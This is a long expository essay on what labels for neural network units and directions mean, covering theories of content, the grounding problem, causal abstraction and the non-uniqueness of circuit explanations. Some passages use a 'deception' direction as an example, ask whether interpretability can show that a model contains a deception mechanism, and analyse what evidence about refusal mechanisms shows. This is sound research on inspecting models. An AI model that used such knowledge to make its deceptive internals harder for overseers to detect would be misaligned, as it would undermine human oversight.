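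To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher alters the activation so that probes for the property become less certain, then checks whether the model does its task worse. For example, a probe's confidence that a text is about Paris might fall from 95 per cent to 50 per cent, which raises its uncertainty from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit. Harding requires every plausible probe for the property to become less certain, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers use the activation. Probes for other properties must give roughly the same outputs as before.

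The model must also get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model has to choose the verb after "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the researcher removes information about number (singular or plural), both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If the model switches to "was", it may perform worse, but that is no evidence that it was using information about number.

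To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that the model misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher changes the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. Harding argues that patching in an activation from another sentence would be a poor substitute, because it assumes that the model represented the other sentence correctly.

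### A mistake or a broader meaning

The misrepresentation test is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the Paris unit is active on the story about the Texan rancher, and the model continues the story with a stroll along the Seine. When a researcher lowers the unit's activity, the continuation returns to cattle. Either of two errors would explain this result. The unit may have wrongly represented the story as being about the French city, or it may have correctly represented the word "Paris" and later layers wrongly linked that word to the city.

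Harding's requirement to leave other properties alone should rule this out, since the researcher would have to change the reading for the city without changing the reading for the word. This is possible only if the two are separate in the activations. Harding suggests running such tests on inputs where the properties diverge, as they do in the table. She allows that it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent if nobody can change one without changing the other.

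Jerry Fodor described the general problem in 1987, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to current networks. Suppose a state normally occurs when dogs are present, but a horse in bad light also causes it. We would like to say that the state represents a dog and is mistaken about the horse, but we could also say that it represents "a dog, or a horse in bad light" and is correct. We can explain away any error by widening the content to include the case that seemed to be a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". If the Paris unit is active on both "the City of Light" and the story about Paris, Texas, it may represent the city and misrepresent the Texas story, or it may represent "the city or the word" and be correct both times.

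Calling a network's output a misclassification also assumes that we know what the network was detecting. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) discusses a network that blinks at photographs of stop signs, but whose response can change when someone puts some coloured tape on the sign. The new response is a misclassification only if the network was detecting stop signs. Otherwise, the tape has helped us find out which property of photographs the network responds to, and there may be no word for that property in any human language.

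*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) drops the third condition, misrepresentation, because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will get lost, while a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine if she keeps to them. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind this behaviour.

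These examples are a good reason not to treat every failure as a sign of misrepresentation. But the second map is still wrong about the side streets, and we can say so only because we know what its lines stand for. Yetman asks whether language models have representations, and he stays neutral on whether they represent the world or only text. Anyone who labels a unit "Paris" is no longer neutral on this and needs to explain when the unit would be wrong.

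### Correlation and selection

On the simplest informational theory, a state is about whatever it carries information about. This relation doesn't depend on an interpreter, and researchers can estimate it with probes. However, the Paris unit carries information about all four candidates and much else, such as whether the text is in French. It carries information about every link in the chain that runs from the city, through what people saw there and what they wrote, to the words that reached the model. The theory gives no reason to say that the unit is about the city rather than another link. It also doesn't allow for error, since a false alarm only weakens the correlation.

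Fodor's solution was to look at how the correlations depend on one another. Horses in bad light cause the "dog" state only because dogs cause it, but dogs would still cause it if horses didn't. On his account, the state's content is the cause on which the others depend. A "Paris" unit would then stand for the French city if its response to Paris, Texas depended on its response to the French city and not the other way round. Researchers could in principle test this by training one response away and checking whether the other survives. But a language model learns about the city mostly through sentences that contain the word "Paris", so the unit's response to the city might well depend on its response to the word, which would make the word the content.

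Teleological theories add a history of selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by doing so, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for their correlation with edges. When they fire at the illusory edge of a Kanizsa triangle, they misrepresent. The theory's great advantage is that function gives a standard that a state can fail to meet. On many versions of the theory, content also depends on the state's consumers, the later processes that use it. In a language model, the consumers are later layers, and selection happens through training.

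The theory gives us facts for choosing between some of the labels. If later layers use the unit only to make "Paris" more likely as the next word, and training strengthened the connection for that reason, the unit's content is plausibly that prediction. If they also use it to produce "Seine", "Métro" and French street names, predicting "Paris" would not alone explain why training kept these connections. To choose between the city and the word, we could look at the training data. Suppose it included many stories set in Paris, Texas, and the unit's activity in those stories made the model's predictions worse. Training would then have pushed against that activity, and any that remains looks like a mistake.

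The facts don't settle which label is true when two candidate concepts coincided throughout training, as with deceptive messages that were nearly always about money. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case in frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark moving things. The frog's detector might represent flies, food or small dark moving things, which nearly always went together in the ponds where frogs evolved. Paris and the capital of France go together just as reliably in ordinary text, so training can hardly have favoured a unit for tracking one rather than the other.

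Critics also object that such a theory, like Dretske's explanation, would not cover a copy that arose by chance. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating a duplicate of a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one, and accept that its states would not be about anything, at least at first. Landau and Keren mention a softer version from Nicholas Shea, on which a swamp creature's states acquire content once it starts to learn from feedback. It isn't clear that this version would cover a deployed model whose weights no longer change.

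Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives a more realistic version of the objection. Suppose, as some philosophers think, that a model's states refer to the world only after people have trained it on feedback. If a model was already optimal, this training would leave its weights unchanged, and we would have two identical models of which only one refers to anything. Engineers routinely copy and back up models, so on this view what a model's states mean would depend on which copy we use. A defender can reply that one of two identical banknotes may still be a forgery.

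### The vector grounding problem

The city can be a candidate only if the states of a model trained on text can be about something other than text. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people read into them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the neural network version of this problem the vector grounding problem, because neural networks compute with vectors rather than symbols.

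Bender and Koller illustrated this doubt in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the patterns in the signals so well that it can cut the cable and answer in each castaway's place. The octopus has never encountered coconuts as the castaways know them, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

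Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing five senses of "grounding". Four of them connect a representation to perception and movement, to other words, to speakers' shared understanding or to a store of knowledge. These links lead to further representations or take meaning for granted. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it is about. They require it to meet the two conditions of the teleological theory, a suitable correlation and a history of selection for that correlation. They don't claim that a grounded model understands anything.

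The correlation is the easier part. A model's states can correlate with the world because people who live in the world wrote its training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because we learned of it from others.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that there has also been selection. They appeal first to the training that follows a model's initial training to predict text, when developers reward the model for answers that people prefer. If raters prefer accurate answers, this later training favours states that help produce them, and an answer's accuracy depends on the world. A state that helps the model place the Louvre in Paris would persist partly because the Louvre is in Paris.

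Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same situation in a huge number of ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. It had directions in its activations that corresponded to the state of the board, and when researchers changed these directions, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But a board game has fixed rules and pieces, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce such internal states only in limited domains.

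Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that training is the wrong kind of selection. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, but a language model that gets something wrong only receives a lower score, and it is the human rater who connects that score to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer, as with uranium, that indirect connections also count. The objection is stronger where the raters are wrong. If most of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour states that track what raters believe over states that track the facts. Raters' beliefs about Paris match the facts, so the history of rewards does not show whether the model's states have the function of tracking the beliefs or the facts.

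Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some of a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard traditional worries about determinate content as misguided because they think a theory of content should be scientific and explanatory. That may be reasonable if the question is whether a model's outputs have any meaning. But someone choosing a label needs to know which features of the world the model represents, and Harding points out that knowing that models can represent the world doesn't tell us this.

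### Positions in a space

On a structural theory, a state's content depends on its relations to other states, whereas on the theories above each state has its content independently. A map works in the structural way. The mark for Paris stands for Paris because it lies in the right relations to the marks for Brussels and Madrid, so no one has to find a separate correlation for every mark. If these relations are wrong, the map is wrong.

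Patel and Pavlick (2022) found a structure of this kind for colours, in an experiment that Yetman describes. They showed a GPT model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent when the pairs were random. They then rotated the whole scheme, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model still scored 36 per cent, although it was unlikely to have seen these pairs before, so it must have been relying on the relations between colours rather than on memorised pairs.

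Philosophers argued about positions in a network's activation space long before large language models existed. From the 1980s on, Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in such a space and that concepts that lie close together have similar meanings. Colour was a natural example, since we can place any colour in a three-dimensional space, where orange lies between red and yellow.

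Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. To say that your concept of red is close to mine, Churchland has to put both in the same space, so he has to say when two spaces have the same dimensions. He can't identify a dimension by its neuron, because you and I have different neurons, and perhaps different numbers of them. If he says that both our dimensions stand for brightness, he has to explain what makes a dimension stand for brightness, so he still has to answer the original question about content, now for the labels on the axes.

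In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell showed how to compare two spaces without labelling any axes. They trained small networks to sort colour samples into categories, varying the number of hidden neurons and how they coded the colours as numbers. For each network, they measured the distance between its activations for every pair of samples, then checked how well these distances correlated with those in other networks. For example, one network might give three samples the activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), while another gives them (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 4) and (1, 5, 1). The networks have different numbers of neurons, but the distances between the samples are 3, 4 and 5 in both. In the experiment, networks with different codings and different numbers of neurons often had very similar distances.

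This answers part of the objection, because it gives a clear sense in which two people with different brains could organise colours in the same way. But the distances don't show that the points are colours, since three cities, or the prices and ages of three wines, could also have distances of 3, 4 and 5. Laakso and Cottrell knew which activations to compare because they had given both networks the same samples.

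*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger and better models increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even when one model handles text and another images, and proposed that they are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren see the same problem here. They reply that a shared pattern of similarities can't solve the disjunction problem, since it doesn't determine what any single state represents or when that state would be in error. The alignment between models may also be weaker than it first appeared. Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that bigger models offer more opportunities for chance alignment, and when they controlled for this, many of the alignments disappeared, though alignment in local structure remained.

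Søgaard gives the structural evidence more weight. Researchers have matched words across two languages using only the geometry of their vectors, without a dictionary, so the matching doesn't always need shared samples. Søgaard argues that this would have been impossible if models learned only syntax and inferences between sentences. But he concedes that the matching connects one set of representations to another, and he calls the result "weak" referential semantics to distinguish it from reference to the world itself.

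Mallory explains a further condition in *Representation in LLMs*. The relations between states represent something only if the system has an operation that uses them. Current language models have such an operation, because their attention heads, which pass information between words, compare vectors with one another. If later layers used the distance between the vectors for Paris and Brussels to answer questions about travel times, that would be a good reason to label the Paris vector as a place rather than a word. It still wouldn't show whether the label should be "Paris" or "the capital of France", since both are in the same place.

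### Chains of communication

Cappelen and Dever think this attention to the inside of the network is mostly misplaced. They compare it to examining the threads in a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable. They favour externalist theories, on which content depends largely on a system's relations to its environment and to a community. Saul Kripke argued, for instance, that a name refers to a thing because someone gave the thing that name and others passed it on. People can talk about Paris even if most of what they believe about it is false.

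A model that has learned from human text arguably joins such a chain. Externalists can then explain the Texas case, because each of the two cities called "Paris" has its own chain. When the model writes "Paris" in a story about the rancher, the word refers to the Texan city, even if the model goes on to place the Seine there. The theory therefore allows for error without appealing to what the model is disposed to do.

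This account works much better for the words a model writes than for the units inside it. Nobody has used a direction in activation space as a name, and a direction that responds to both cities might belong to both chains or to neither. Søgaard adds that a purely externalist theory can't account for the influence of a model's random starting weights, though he is unsure whether externalists need to. If two models learned from the same texts but ended up with different units, we couldn't work out from their relations to the community which unit in which model stands for Paris. We would have to look inside the models, if only to find out which texts shaped which unit.

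### Interpretations that predict

In a 1987 essay, Daniel Dennett described an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. If it accepts a worthless metal slug, it has made a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where it accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size and weight. If the new owners chose the machine for that purpose, it seems to be working correctly, and accepting a real American quarter might now count as the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett concluded that, for machines and people alike, there is no deeper fact about what an internal state means beyond what the system is for and which interpretation makes best sense of it.

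Dennett was mainly concerned with whole systems, but his view can be extended to a single unit. The label "Paris" would then be correct if treating the unit as standing for Paris is a good, simple way to predict what the network will do. Egan would call the label a gloss, but for Dennett a pattern that supports good predictions is real enough. His view also gives researchers a practical way to choose between labels, which is to write down what each one predicts and compare. If the unit is active before "Paris" in the sentence about Helen, and raising its activity makes the model write "Paris" but never "Seine", then "'Paris' comes next" is a better label than "Paris".

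The usual objection is that this makes content depend on who is predicting. An observer who could follow every multiplication would not need the label, but the unit would presumably still be about Paris. Dennett replied that such an observer would miss a pattern that is really there. A tie, in which two labels predict equally well, is more troublesome, and Dennett accepted that content is then indeterminate. This will not satisfy someone who believes there must be a fact of the matter, but no rival theory has yet identified such a fact for the city and the capital.

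### More than one answer

Several writers doubt that one theory has to cover every unit. Søgaard thinks it is natural to explain what a model's colour concepts refer to by its internal structure, and what names refer to by chains of communication. On this view, labelling a direction "orange" would require evidence about neighbouring directions, while labelling one "Paris" would require evidence about where the name came from.

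Mallory argues that a single language model uses several formats of representation, just as English includes both names and sentences. Directions carry some content, and distances between activations carry other content. Some tokens work like arbitrary names, with no meaningful structure connecting them to what they stand for, while other parts of the model work more like maps.

Whether a label is true may also depend on the task. Harding ties representation to a particular task, so the same unit might represent the city of Paris when the model answers geography questions but only the word when it corrects spelling. Yetman objects that much of a representation's usefulness comes from serving many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city. Williams and colleagues, who judge decompositions by their purpose, would presumably side with Harding. The disagreement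 is partly empirical. If a unit affects the model's output in the same way across geography, history and travel, one label will do for all three. Otherwise, a label is misleading unless it specifies the task.

There may also be no good human word for what a unit tracks. In a blog post looking back on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien because its training is so unlike human life. For example, a unit might track something useful for predicting text that covers most of Paris, a little of Vienna and the plots of certain films. "Paris" would then be a false label even though no better one was available, and the unit's response to Vienna would not be a mistake.

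Cappelen and Dever doubt that it would be any easier to give up on content and treat the unit merely as evidence, the way we use a barometer without asking what the needle means. A past correlation is useful only if it will continue to hold, and a network's success on its training examples doesn't show which of several correlated properties it picked up. They suspect that a satisfactory theory of when to trust such evidence would be close to a theory of content.

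In the example of the two capitals, if France moved its government to Lyon, we could not tell from the unit's history or its label "Paris" whether the unit would become active on the next day's political news. We would have to run the text through the model.

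## What mathematics fixes and leaves open

Someone who distrusts words like "Paris" could describe only how the parts of a network affect one another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but a useful description has to omit most of them. If those facts singled out one simplified description, researchers could agree on it before arguing about the words.

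### Matching an algorithm to a network

A causal abstraction is a mapping from a network to a simpler algorithm under which interventions on both have matching effects. In symbols,

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

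*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then S + z, and that the activation at some location L holds S. We can test this with an interchange intervention. With the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S = 3 and outputs 6. With the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes S = 9. If we set S to 9 in the base run, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. We then do the same to the network, replacing the activation at L in the base run with the one from the source run. If the network uses the activation at L as S, its output should also change from 6 to 12.

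One success is weak evidence that L holds x + y, because the patch would also give 12 if L held y + z (1 + 11) or x + z (2 + 10). With the source input (4, 5, 0), the output should still be 12 if L holds x + y, but 6 if it holds either of the other sums. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, which can all be tested, but for a language model researchers can only test a sample.

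If every pair agrees, and the same is true of another location that holds z, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. We have learned that L carries x + y and that later layers use it as the algorithm uses S. A probe could find x + y in a location that no later layer uses, but patching that location would leave the output at 6. A perfect score is therefore good evidence for the use claim and for a role claim stated in the algorithm's terms. Like other measurements of a network's activity, it can't establish the content claim on its own.

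*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a match also doesn't tell us where the network keeps each variable. To locate the variables, we need an alignment that gives each variable in the algorithm its own part of the network. The strictest kind gives each variable a separate group of neurons. But a network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other things, so researchers often change coordinates, make the swap in the new coordinates and change back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) searches for suitable coordinates by training them to make the interventions match.

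*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs were matching or both were mismatched. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Researchers could not align this algorithm with any groups of neurons in the network, but they succeeded after rotating the activation space.

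### The same function in different directions

Why should anyone be free to rotate the activation space? Take the activation (2, 1, 0) again, with its reading of 2.2 along the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). A next layer that multiplies this reading by 3 and subtracts 5 has the weights (2.4, 1.8, 0), and it computes

2.4 × 2 + 1.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 − 5 = 1.6

Now rotate the space so that (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0). The activation turns into (2.2, −0.4, 0). If we rotate the weights to match, they become (3, 0, 0), and the next layer computes

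3 × 2.2 + 0 × (−0.4) + 0 × 0 − 5 = 1.6

The two versions agree on every input. In the first, the "deception" direction runs across two neurons, and in the second it has a neuron to itself. In general, we can replace an activation h by Rh and the next weights W by WR⁻¹, where R is any matrix whose effect can be undone, because

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

R doesn't have to be a rotation, and other choices can also change the angles between directions. For example, if R adds the second number to the first, (1, 0) stays where it is but (0, 1) moves to (1, 1). The two directions were at right angles and are now 45 degrees apart. So the function a network computes doesn't always determine whether the directions for two concepts overlap.

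The effects of steering carry over to the new network. If adding a certain vector made the old network write about Paris, adding R times that vector makes the new one do the same. The mathematics leaves open which vectors to count as the network's parts.

Many layers remove most of this freedom with an elementwise nonlinearity, a step that applies the same curved or bent function to each number separately. A common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. It leaves (2, 1, 0) alone but turns the rotated activation (2.2, −0.4, 0) into (2.2, 0, 0), and no choice of later weights can make up for such losses on every input. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis remain possible for several nonlinearities:

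| Step applied to each number | Changes of basis that the next weights can undo |
|---|---|
| none | any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number |
| sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) | reordering the neurons |

Researchers transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a change that ReLU permits than after a random rotation. In another experiment, they rotated the activations of a larger image network away from its neurons, and the share of units that matched a human concept fell. The share didn't fall in two networks with no nonlinearity at the corresponding point. These results give a reason to label individual neurons in some layers, but not in all.

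In a transformer, some neurons inside a layer pass through a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, so we generally can't rotate their activations without changing what the network computes. We can rotate the whole residual stream, where researchers often look for directions and SAE features, if we adjust every layer that reads from it or writes to it.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

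Once researchers may change coordinates, they have to decide how complicated the change can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. Their theorem covers interventions that use values from other runs, as interchange interventions do, and it makes five assumptions:

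1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. The activation at every layer still identifies the input exactly.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct answers.

An example shows roughly why this works. A network adds y and z first and then adds x, but also keeps a copy of the three digits that it never uses. Most people would say that it doesn't compute x + y. But the activation identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the digits, add x and y, and output the sum as S. When we change S from 3 to 9, the map has to turn its coordinates back into an activation. The third assumption guarantees that some activation makes the network output 12, and the map can return that one, so the algorithm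 passes the test even though it is the map that adds x and y.

Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable, although the second and third can fail. They show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding. They also describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because the map needs perfect information about the network and its activations, so it was unclear whether anyone could find such maps in practice.

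Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that a flexible nonlinear map can often align an algorithm with a model. In one task, a language model is given a text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to answer "Juana". The algorithm they tested uses the order in which the names appear to pick the one that hasn't been repeated. They tried to match it to four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but the map could align the algorithm with all four. When the models had random weights, the match was perfect at every size. These untrained models could not do the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

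Linear maps gave more plausible results. For the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the model stores the relevant information linearly, but they say they can't justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They recommend linear maps to researchers who already have reason to expect linear representations. Other researchers have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no principled way of doing so.

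Even a linear map can lead the test to attribute an effect to a neuron that has no causal role. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a case in which the map uses a direction halfway between such a neuron and a direction that does affect the output, and so treats the two as a single variable.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

The trouble also arises without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and count how many passed the field's own tests. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One possible algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first",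 then checks whether either holds.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, here meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly after they removed everything else. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit so that the gates fitted the neurons' activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

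They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The larger number is less worrying because an interpretation only had to fit the neurons' activity, and as with Shagrir's gate, moving the line between 0 and 1 often gives a different logic gate. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because each passed every interchange intervention. Someone who insists on causal evidence would have to accept them all, even though they differ in what computation they describe or where in the network they place it.

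| | Smallest networks (2 neurons per hidden layer) | Largest networks (5 neurons per hidden layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of perfect mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

As the table shows, the numbers grew quickly with size. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. This gives some hope that large models are less ambiguous, since they have to do many things with the same neurons. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

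Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can look for alternatives to a particular one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families, using questions in ordinary language. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit. The resulting circuits differed and were not functionally interchangeable.

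Several explanations may be true at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that models can run more than one algorithm for the same task in parallel, in which case a complete account should include them all. This may explain some of the extra circuits, but it can't explain why a single group of neurons counts as AND in one interpretation and as OR in another. Méloux and colleagues add that uniqueness may not matter if we only want to predict or control a network. It matters more if we want to say that a network contains a mechanism for deception, since an equally good rival explanation might not involve deception.

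### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a new version of an old problem. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Searle made a similar argument in 1992. Many philosophers replied that a mapping must also match the causal relations between physical states and cover what would have happened under other conditions. The new theorem is stronger because every algorithm for the task still fits the network even when the mapping must match the effects of interventions.

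They respond that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that the network implements all these algorithms if we permit every map. In principle, we could even use each one to control the network. But they deny that every such claim explains much, and they illustrate this with the task about two pairs of objects.

A circuit could work out the final answer in a single step and store it in D₂, while also recording in D₁ whether the first pair matches, with nothing reading D₁. We can always work out from D₁ and D₂ whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "alike", the second pair must match too. A suitable change of variables turns this circuit into the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results, even though it seems wrong to say that the circuit checks the second pair separately.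 However, setting one variable in the algorithm may then require us to replace whole functions in the circuit, where changing a stored value would normally be enough.

For a fixed list of inputs, Geiger, Harding and Icard see no reason to ask for more than this. But we nearly always want to know how a system will handle new inputs, or what it will do after further training. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she does it by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. A map built only to fit the shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. We should therefore prefer maps that pick out parts the system relies on to handle new inputs.

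Consistent with this, a map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names mostly failed on sentences with different names. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables using only linear maps and could then predict how models would do on variants of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira.

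Generalisation to new cases is a reasonable standard for choosing a map, but it doesn't pick out a unique description, because it depends on which new cases we care about and two maps may generalise equally well. It also doesn't always favour linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks do have such variables. The three researchers expect the right restriction on maps to differ between kinds of system and task.

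### What observation and intervention can recover

A researcher also needs to know how strong a claim her evidence supports, whatever maps she allows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy and apply it to refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
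|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual: on a prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

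Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual question, the third row, has to specify what stays fixed as well as what changes. This holds even though a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. If we remove one unit and a later unit makes up for the loss, the model may still refuse. Whether the first unit was necessary then depends on whether we let the later one react.

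Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. They found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, but they don't conclude that the findings were wrong. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

Even the right kind of evidence may leave several answers open. Joshi and colleagues ask which variables researchers can recover from activations at all. Suppose an autoencoder only has to rebuild its input. If the encoder mixes its features in some reversible way and the decoder first undoes the mixing, the reconstruction is exactly as good as it would be without the mixing. This is another change of basis, though here it can also be nonlinear. So we can't conclude from a low reconstruction error that one feature stands for speech and another for music,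 since an equally good solution could blend the two. The sparsity penalty in an SAE narrows the choice, but several sparse solutions may score about equally well.

More varied data can help, because some mathematical results guarantee the recovery of the underlying variables, up to their order and scale, if those variables change in enough different ways across the data. If sentiment and topic always change together, no method of this kind can separate them. To separate "deception" from "messages about money", researchers would need honest messages about money and deceptive ones about something else. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

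How much we need to recover depends on what we want to do. A classifier that separates deceptive from honest texts works equally well after any invertible linear mixing of the variables. Finding the group of directions that belong to a concept may be enough to steer a model, but editing a single fact requires finding the individual variable.

### Equivalent and concise interpretations

Perhaps we could avoid naming an algorithm and ask only whether two networks work in the same way, as Sun and Toneva (2026) do in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they alter parts of a network that don't matter for the task, producing variants that should share its interpretation. They then check whether a second network's activations resemble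 the variants' activations as closely as the original network's do, up to a linear transformation.

Researchers tested this comparison method on networks that judge whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with one another. Networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, but only 0.01 against networks with counting algorithms.

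A score of 0.43 leaves open whether two ways of sorting are the same algorithm. They are if we only care that the network sorts, but not if we care about the order in which it does so. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and they show that a definition without one has absurd consequences. Their method lets us compare two networks without using human words, but we still have to decide which differences count.

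*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose between explanations. An explanation should describe each part of a model well enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, and the descriptions should combine into an account of the whole. Among the explanations that do this within an agreed error, we should prefer the shortest. This would rule out many of the gerrymandered maps, since a map that looks up every input has a long description.

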